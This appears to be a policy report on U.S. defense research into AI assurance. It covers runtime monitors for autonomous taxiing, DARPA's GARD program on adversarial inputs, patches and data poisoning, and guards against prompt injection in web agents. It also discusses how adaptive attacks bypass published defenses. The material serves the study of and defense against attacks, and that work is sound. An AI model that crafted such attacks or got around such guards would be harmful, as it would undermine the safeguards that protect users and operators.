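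For that reason the program also developed runtime monitors, which check the system while it operates. The 2-meter limit applies to the aircraft's true position, but the software has only an estimate. If engineers know that the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.5 meters, the monitor can intervene when the estimated distance reaches 1.5 meters, because below that point the true distance must be less than 2 meters. If the estimate could be wrong by 3 meters, the aircraft might be over the limit even when the estimated distance is zero, so the monitor would need other information, perhaps from a second sensor.

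An assurance case is a structured argument that brings this evidence together. Its main claim might be that the aircraft won't run off the side of the runway. The 2-meter limit, the conditional proof, the simulator results and the monitor would all come under that claim. The argument also has to cover particular threats. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers a faulty controller and hidden runway markings, on a wet runway at dusk. DARPA showed potential bidders a diagram in which some of the evidence is conditional and monitors operate alongside it. For instance, if water hides the markings, evidence from tests with visible markings no longer supports the claim, and the aircraft should slow down or stop.

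Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota demonstrated a monitor of this kind on Boeing's system. When they simulated a defect in the learned component, the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. The result is useful, but a defect that engineers create themselves is easier to catch than one nobody expected. Taxiing is also an easier case than the damaged drone in the Texas MURI project, because an aircraft on the ground can stop.

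Developers are now building monitors for AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as browsing websites. *WARD* (2026) describes a guard that looks for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions that attackers place where a web agent will read them. Nobody has a formula, comparable to the 2-meter limit, that separates a malicious instruction from an innocent one, so the guard is itself a learned model and can make mistakes. The assurance case for such an agent would have to rely mostly on tests.

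### Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception

Those tests offer little assurance if an attacker can find inputs that the testers didn't try. GARD, which DARPA planned to start in December 2019, dealt with this problem. An adversarial input is one altered to make a model go wrong. An image classifier combines information from thousands of pixels, so many tiny changes can add up to a different answer even if a person can't see them. An attacker can also use a visible object, such as a printed patch that makes a detector miss the person wearing it. Some attacks require full knowledge of the model, but others need only query access or a similar model to practice on. GARD also covered poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

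DARPA's main measure was how much of the accuracy lost to an attack a defense could restore:

score = (M - P) / (N - P)

Here N is the system's accuracy when nobody is attacking it, P is its accuracy under attack with no defense, and M is its accuracy under attack with the new defense. A perfect defense scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. For images, the target score increased from 0.3 in the first phase to 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third.

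The shared test platform, Armory, supplied models, attacks and simple defenses for comparison. In one test in Armory's *Scenarios*, a model sorted overhead images into 45 kinds of scene. It was right 93 percent of the time, but only 6 percent after an attacker made faint changes to the images. Compressing the images as JPEGs, which blurs some of these changes, raised accuracy to 40 percent. The defense's score is the share of lost accuracy it recovered, (40 - 6) / (93 - 6), or about 0.39.

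So ordinary image compression beat the first-phase target on this test. But the attack was designed for the undefended model, and an attacker who knew about the compression could look for changes that survive it. Compression also didn't help against a visible patch, where accuracy was 23 percent without compression and 21 percent with it.

DARPA also compared each new defense with an existing one, dividing the accuracy the new defense restored by the accuracy the existing one restored. By the third phase, the target for sound and video was a ratio above 100. No defense can restore more accuracy than the attack removed, so a team could reach this target only if the existing defense restored less than 1 percent of the lost accuracy. The target may therefore reflect the weakness of existing defenses as much as DARPA's expectations for new ones.

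Armory's results were mixed on whether a second sensor helps against attacks. One model combined radar and optical images to identify types of terrain and buildings. A patch covering 5 percent of the image from just one of the two sensors cut its accuracy from 58 percent to zero. In simulated street scenes, however, adding depth data to a camera seemed to help. A small patch cut the detection score from 0.43 to 0.19 with the camera alone, but only from 0.51 to 0.48 with both. Each street test used just ten images, so this is weak evidence. A second sensor probably helps only if the model can still give the right answer when one sensor is wrong.

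These figures are for the simple models and defenses that Armory provided, which GARD's teams were supposed to improve on. DARPA (2021) reported that developers in the field commonly expected a defense to work against many attacks, then found that even minor deviations defeated it. Draper didn't think anyone could devise a single defense that would be "perfect forever". Google's researchers on the program published a set of deliberately broken defenses so that others could practice finding the flaws. DARPA's *GARD* page lists tools and training materials but gives no final score against the 0.95 target. The tools are the program's clearest result, and some of them went to the CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

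Outside research supports his caution. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined thirteen published defenses, including their source code, and designed attacks for each one. It argued against crediting a defense until it has faced a strong attacker who adapts to it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven defenses against patches that hide people from detectors. Against standard patches, the best defense raised the average detection score from about 31 to 77 out of 100. Adaptive attacks could still "substantially bypass" existing defenses, although defenses that used complex or partly random models held up relatively well.

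Some of the evidence for language models is more hopeful, but it has the same limitation. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports testing a defense against prompt injection with an automated attacker that used feedback on its successes to write new attacks. The researchers tried the five most successful attacks against the defense, and few got through. This shows resistance to one method of adapting attacks, and a more skilled attacker or one with a larger budget might do better.

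*WARD* trains its guard against an attacking model that adapts. The attacker gets up to five attempts to rewrite each malicious prompt to get past the guard, and *WARD* then retrains the guard on the prompts that succeed. This should make the guard harder to fool, but the guard learns only from the attacks this attacker finds.

It is also unclear how well laboratory attacks would work in a war. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers in most demonstrations had complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. A real enemy might have neither. DARPA's SABER program (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) addresses this question, which GARD did not cover because it excluded attacks on military systems.

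### Later programs

Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to facts. A network might identify a building in an image, and a rule might forbid a drone to fly over it. Engineers can inspect the rule and prove what follows from it, but they still need evidence that the network will recognize the building. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) named the teams that September. Some would develop algorithms, others would develop methods of assurance, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory would test the results. The teams were to start with games and finish with a live exercise in which an autonomous system carries out a whole reconnaissance mission. This would be much harder than taxiing, because the system would have to understand its surroundings and choose its own route while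 staying safe.

The ASIMOV program (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) seeks benchmarks for how well autonomous systems handle ethically difficult situations. In *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, Arizona State University describes its project with the University of New South Wales to measure both how ethically difficult a task is and a system's ability to perform it. Measuring difficulty separately makes sense, because a drone that behaves well in an empty desert may not do so in a crowded town. But the researchers will need an agreed way to decide which tasks are harder and which actions are right. The same problem applies to the Air Force's fiscal 2026 MURI topic on machine ethics.

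DARPA is also funding work on guarantees for large language models. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes plans by researchers there and at New York University to make models answer consistently, cope with unfamiliar tasks and resist attacks. One of their tools is a mathematical technique called smoothing. In a simple version, software would give a model many variations of a question and take the most common answer. If 90 out of 100 variations produce the same answer, a small change to the original question is unlikely to alter the result. But a small change is hard to define in language, because adding the word "not" can reverse an order's meaning.

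## How is university research meant to reach defense systems, and does it?

University teams and DARPA's contractors produce papers, software and test results, but a defense company builds what its contract requires. The Defense Department expects military needs to shape the research, and expects the results to become tools, tests and eventually requirements. Several offices share this work, and none controls all of it.

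### From military needs to research topics

Defense needs first appear in strategy documents. The department issued a National Defense Science and Technology Strategy in 2023, and the Army, Navy and Air Force have their own strategies. Topic chiefs in the services' research offices then choose the MURI topics.

GAO's audit *Defense Research and Engineering* (February 2026) found that no law or policy requires the services to align their strategies with the department's. The Navy's strategy mostly aligned, but the Army's mostly did not. The Air Force had last updated its strategy in 2019, before the department adopted its AI Ethical Principles, so an Air Force topic chief would have to look elsewhere for guidance on trustworthy AI. The chiefs behind the fiscal 2026 topic on machine ethics did so, citing the principles and the 2022 Pathway.

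The department meant the Pathway's lines of effort to produce tools, processes and resources, according to GAO's October audit. The CDAO had the clearest research task that became public. In *RAI Chief Diane Staheli*, a December 2022 interview published by the CDAO, Staheli said the office was starting an academic consortium to encourage basic research on Responsible AI and introduce students to defense problems. It is unclear what became of the consortium. Even if it succeeded, it could only suggest MURI topics, because the CDAO doesn't write them.

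The Defense Innovation Board called for a MURI project on AI safety in October 2019. The closest match, the Navy's topic on evaluating generative AI, appeared in March 2025, almost five and a half years later, which gives a rough idea of how long this process takes. The topic could hardly have taken this form much earlier, since large generative models were not in wide use in 2019, but the board already had the same basic worry about testing.

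A reorganization may help research reach defense systems faster. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth put the department's innovation organizations under a single chief technology officer and told them to focus on "outcomes that matter for the warfighter", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). This could bring topic chiefs closer to the people who need the research. It could also favor work that becomes useful within a year or two, which basic research seldom does.

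### From papers to requirements

Research results can reach the Department of Defense in several ways. Anyone there can read the papers, and students trained on a grant may later work for a defense laboratory or contractor. The department also holds meetings to share results. Its *Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) Program Review* describes a two-day meeting in August 2016 on the projects begun in fiscal 2014. One aim was to introduce the department's technical leaders and managers to new findings.

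Turning a research finding into a requirement takes more work. Suppose a university team publishes a way to test whether a model's answer changes when someone rewords a question. A program manager who wants to use the test must decide which questions represent the system's intended use, how often the answer may change, and how much testing is enough.

Say the manager requires that the answer change in fewer than 1 percent of cases. If the true rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of passing n randomly chosen tests in a row would be

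0.99ⁿ

This falls below 5 percent when n reaches 299. A contractor would therefore need about 300 tests without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the model meets the requirement. A chatbot can take 300 tests in an afternoon, but a drone might need 300 flights across all the conditions in which it is supposed to work.

The university's paper supplies the method, but someone in the Defense Department has to choose the numbers and pay for the tests. GAO survey results reported by EconoTimes suggest that this step is often missing.

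The public record probably understates how much research the department uses. According to the Office of Naval Research's *Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative (MURI)*, the fiscal 2026 call for proposals, the policy of open publication covers basic research and applied research done on a university campus, but not technology development or prototypes. Work on a method may therefore stop being published as the method gets close to use in a real system.

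### A fellowship for laboratory scientists

The Laboratory-University Collaboration Initiative is a more direct link. It pairs scientists at defense laboratories with professors who have a MURI grant or a Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, the department's main award for individual researchers. Each project can receive up to $200,000 a year for three years. In 2025 the Department of Defense received 59 white papers, shortlisted 22 proposals and chose 14 projects, which involve 20 laboratory scientists.

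Anthony Fragoso of the Army's Cold Regions Research and Engineering Laboratory leads one of the projects, "Automated Test Generation for Arctic AI and Autonomy", with Richard Murray of the California Institute of Technology as his partner. The department didn't say which award made Murray eligible, so the project may not build on a MURI grant.

Automated test generation generally means using software to search for the conditions most likely to make a system fail, as Fremont and colleagues did with Boeing's taxiing software. The Arctic is a sensible place to try it because field tests there are expensive, and snow or low light could cause errors in a vehicle trained elsewhere. If software can identify the combinations of ice, light and terrain most likely to cause failures, engineers can spend less of the short testing season on routine runs.

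But such a search would not replace the 300 random tests, because it looks for failures on purpose, and the share of its tests that fail doesn't show how often the vehicle would fail in ordinary use. A requirement based on this method would have to take a different form, perhaps that the contractor search for a set number of hours and fix every serious fault it finds.

The fellowship addresses the risk that a university team will break up when its research grant ends. A laboratory scientist is more likely to stay, and knows the equipment and the people who test it. But the program is small. Its 14 projects will cost at most $8.4 million over three years, little more than a single MURI grant, and only two are in the category that includes AI. A three-year project chosen in 2025 would end in about 2028, so it is too early to expect a requirement from the Arctic work.

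### What happened to GARD's tools

DARPA's handover of software from GARD, its program to defend AI against deceptive attacks, is better documented. In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran the program, said DARPA had given some of the tools to the CDAO, which could customize them for the department's needs. He called the CDAO a natural partner because it serves the whole department, so one handover might reach every service. DefenseScoop, which reported his remarks, also found that the department had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025, when the program was ending. Because attackers keep inventing new methods, the tools would still need updates, and somebody else would have to pay for them.

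Official sources confirm that the tools are publicly available. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* credits them to researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, describes the same tools in nearly the same words, so the department's testers at least know about them. But no official source seems to confirm that the CDAO uses them.

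Some evidence also suggests that the handover didn't accomplish much by itself. A year after Turek's remarks, DARPA (2025) prepared slides for potential bidders on SABER, its newer program on attacks against military AI. In them, it said that no defense organization had proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. It added that the department lacked adequate tools for these teams and a place where they could combine physical, digital and cyber attacks. DARPA had a reason to emphasize the gaps because it was introducing a new program, and it wanted red teams to use hacking and electronic warfare, which went well beyond GARD. Even so, the department evidently still had no working system for testing AI against attack.

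A MURI result could also reach the military through a DARPA program. For example, the Texas MURI team and DARPA's Assured Autonomy program shared the goal of providing guarantees for aircraft whose software learns. But no public account seems to trace a particular AI result from a MURI grant through DARPA to a system in use. The best-documented overlap between MURI and DARPA is in chemistry.

### What evaluations of MURI have found

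In 1987 DARPA sponsored one of the first MURI grants, for a Harvard team led by the chemist George Whitesides. The team found that certain molecules arrange themselves into a layer one molecule thick on gold. It then developed microcontact printing, which uses a rubbery stamp to print these molecules in patterns. *DoD's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) Program* (Belanich, Buckley and colleagues, 2014) counts five key patents from the work, over 1,300 patents derived from them, and 16 companies. The Army founded an institute for soldier nanotechnology in 2002, 15 years after the grant began.

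The only formal evaluation of MURI to have become public seems to be a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, for the Defense Department's director for basic research. The evaluators counted papers, citations, patents and derived patents, and interviewed researchers and program managers. They then chose 25 of more than 600 grants to describe in detail.

The average grant led to about 40 peer-reviewed papers, which together were cited over 1,000 times. About a quarter of grants produced patents, roughly four each, so the program averaged about one patent per grant. These figures are good evidence that MURI supports productive scientists, but they don't establish how much the program increased their output, because researchers who can win such a large grant might have published nearly as much with other money.

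The study is much weaker evidence that the research reaches the military. Belanich and colleagues chose the 25 projects, about 4 percent of all the grants, because they were successful, so the study doesn't show how useful the other 96 percent were to the military. The evaluators also warned that researchers had documented and acknowledged MURI funding inconsistently, and suggested regularly collecting data on military impact. Most of the 25 projects concerned materials, optics or electronics, and the study appeared before the AI grants of 2014 and 2018 could have had much effect.

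The department's own examples have the same gap. Its October 2026 announcement of new awards, which Newsroom America carried, named achievements in solid-acid fuel cells, X-ray imaging and self-assembled materials. The last is the Harvard work, which was by then almost 40 years old. The fiscal 2024 announcement named quantum methods and landmine detection. Neither list included AI. A press release has room for only a few favorites, and the Harvard research took many years to prove useful. The omissions therefore don't show that the AI grants failed, but they leave the department without a public example of success in AI.

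In February 2024, the department set up a group to track technology transitions, which may eventually lead to better records. GAO reported that tracking them was difficult because people had generally counted a transition only when a technology became part of a program to buy equipment. A 2022 memorandum had widened the definition to include fielding a new capability or passing a technology to industry or another agency. One official estimated that the department collected data on only 70 to 80 percent of the services' technology projects.

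Records for prototypes look much better. In fiscal 2023, 42 of the 50 projects (84 percent) in three prototyping programs moved into a military service's established program. But in the largest program, the services typically pay at least half the cost, so a project usually has a customer before it begins. A MURI team may not know who its customer would be. The department has no comparable figure for MURI.

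### A five-year grant and a 30-day deadline

The Navy's topic on evaluating generative AI shows how hard it is for basic research to keep up with policy. The table compares the timetable for fiscal 2026 MURI awards with deadlines in the January 2026 AI strategy.

| Date | MURI awards | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Call for proposals | |
| May 2, 2025 | White papers due | |
| September 5, 2025 | Full proposals due | |
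| January 2026 | Planned selection of winners | Strategy issued on January 9 |
| April 9, 2026 | | Benchmarks for "objectivity" due |
| May 1, 2026 | Planned start of work | |
| July 8, 2026 | | "Any lawful use" contract language due |
| October 29, 2026 | Awards announced | |
| Late 2031 | End of five years' work, if it began when the department announced the awards | |

The CDAO had to produce its benchmarks three weeks before university teams were supposed to begin studying how to evaluate these models. The awards became public about six months after the planned start, though some teams may have begun work before the announcement. It is possible that nobody won a grant under this topic.

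The strategy allows 30 days for giving users a new model, while a research project lasts five years, so the models in use in 2031 will probably be very different from the first ones a team tests. The Navy anticipated this problem by asking for methods that work on any pre-trained model. A team can also publish during the project, so a useful paper might appear in 2028.

Even a useful paper might not lead to quick action. GAO found that a technology project can take almost two years to get money after someone proposes it in the department's budget process, so a project based on a paper from early 2028 might start in about 2030. Open software could be much faster, because a tester who found a team's code online could try it the same day without asking for a new budget.

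### Money and security checks

A MURI grant comes with no guaranteed funding for the next stage of work. The fiscal 2026 call from the Office of Naval Research excludes proposals to supplement existing projects, so a team cannot use the next competition to extend an existing project.

The services control much of the later funding and may have other priorities. Officials under the research and engineering chief told GAO that combatant commands had sometimes asked for technology that was ready to use but wasn't in any service's budget. The same officials generally had less than two weeks to review the services' research budgets, and saw only the main totals. GAO suggested that Congress consider giving their office the power to certify those budgets. That might help a good research result get funded, although a service could reasonably object to paying for something it doesn't want.

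For fiscal 2026 the department requested nearly $180 billion for research, development and testing, including more than $20 billion for science and technology. Basic research is only part of the science and technology request, which also covers applied research and technology development.

Total awards to universities have shrunk recently. MURI gave $221 million to 30 teams in fiscal 2024, according to the Department of Defense, and $150 million to 20 teams in fiscal 2026. The number of white papers rose from 276 to 451, so the share that led to a grant fell from about 11 percent to 4.4 percent. A separate program that buys laboratory equipment for universities gave out $161 million in fiscal 2024 and $43 million in fiscal 2025. These figures cover two programs over a few years, and a single year's total can be unusual, but they suggest that good proposals are now less likely to be funded.

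Universities must also pass research security checks. The department's inspector general found that a staff of two was too small to oversee the vetting of 27,000 research awards for ties to adversaries, and the department now plans to screen researchers with AI. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) explains that writing a paper with a scientist in China isn't enough to disqualify someone. Officials must look at each researcher's outside funding and affiliations. David Cattler, a former head of the agency that screens people for security clearances, thinks automated tools are good at finding patterns but human analysts should judge the context. Human judgment seems especially important in AI safety, where a joint paper with Chinese colleagues may be ordinary open science.

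In August 2026, the department ordered 30 universities to audit their ties with foreign organizations it considered security risks. *DOW Orders Research Partner Audits From 30 Universities* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the department announced the order on August 17 and wanted findings and corrective action by August 31. The universities' eligibility for federal research money was at stake, so an AI team could lose funding because of a partnership elsewhere in its university. The audits can protect unpublished data and sensitive equipment, but adversaries can still read MURI papers because the department wants the work published.

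### Judging basic research by its own aims

Defenders of basic research can reply that counting fielded systems is the wrong test. Belanich and colleagues note that the department's own instruction on basic research justifies funding it both for new knowledge that supports later military technology and for the training of scientists and engineers. The Harvard grant did well by this standard long before the Army founded its institute. It supported 50 students, junior scientists and visiting scholars, many of whom became professors or industrial researchers.

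Open publication also makes it hard to trace who benefits. An engineer at an AI company might read a MURI paper on hallucination and use it to improve a commercial model, which the department then buys. The research would have reached the military even if no defense official had heard of it. This could be more common in AI than in other fields because the department relies heavily on commercial models.

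This is a good reason not to judge MURI by fielded systems alone, but it doesn't excuse the lack of records. The department promises practical results. When it announced the fiscal 2024 awards, Bindu Nair, then director of its basic research office, said that combining disciplines can "hasten the transition of basic research funding to practical applications". The department could check whether this happens fairly cheaply by asking each team, when its grant ends and again five years later, who has used its methods and where its students now work. Some uses would remain secret or unknown, but the answers would at least cover unsuccessful grants as well as famous ones.
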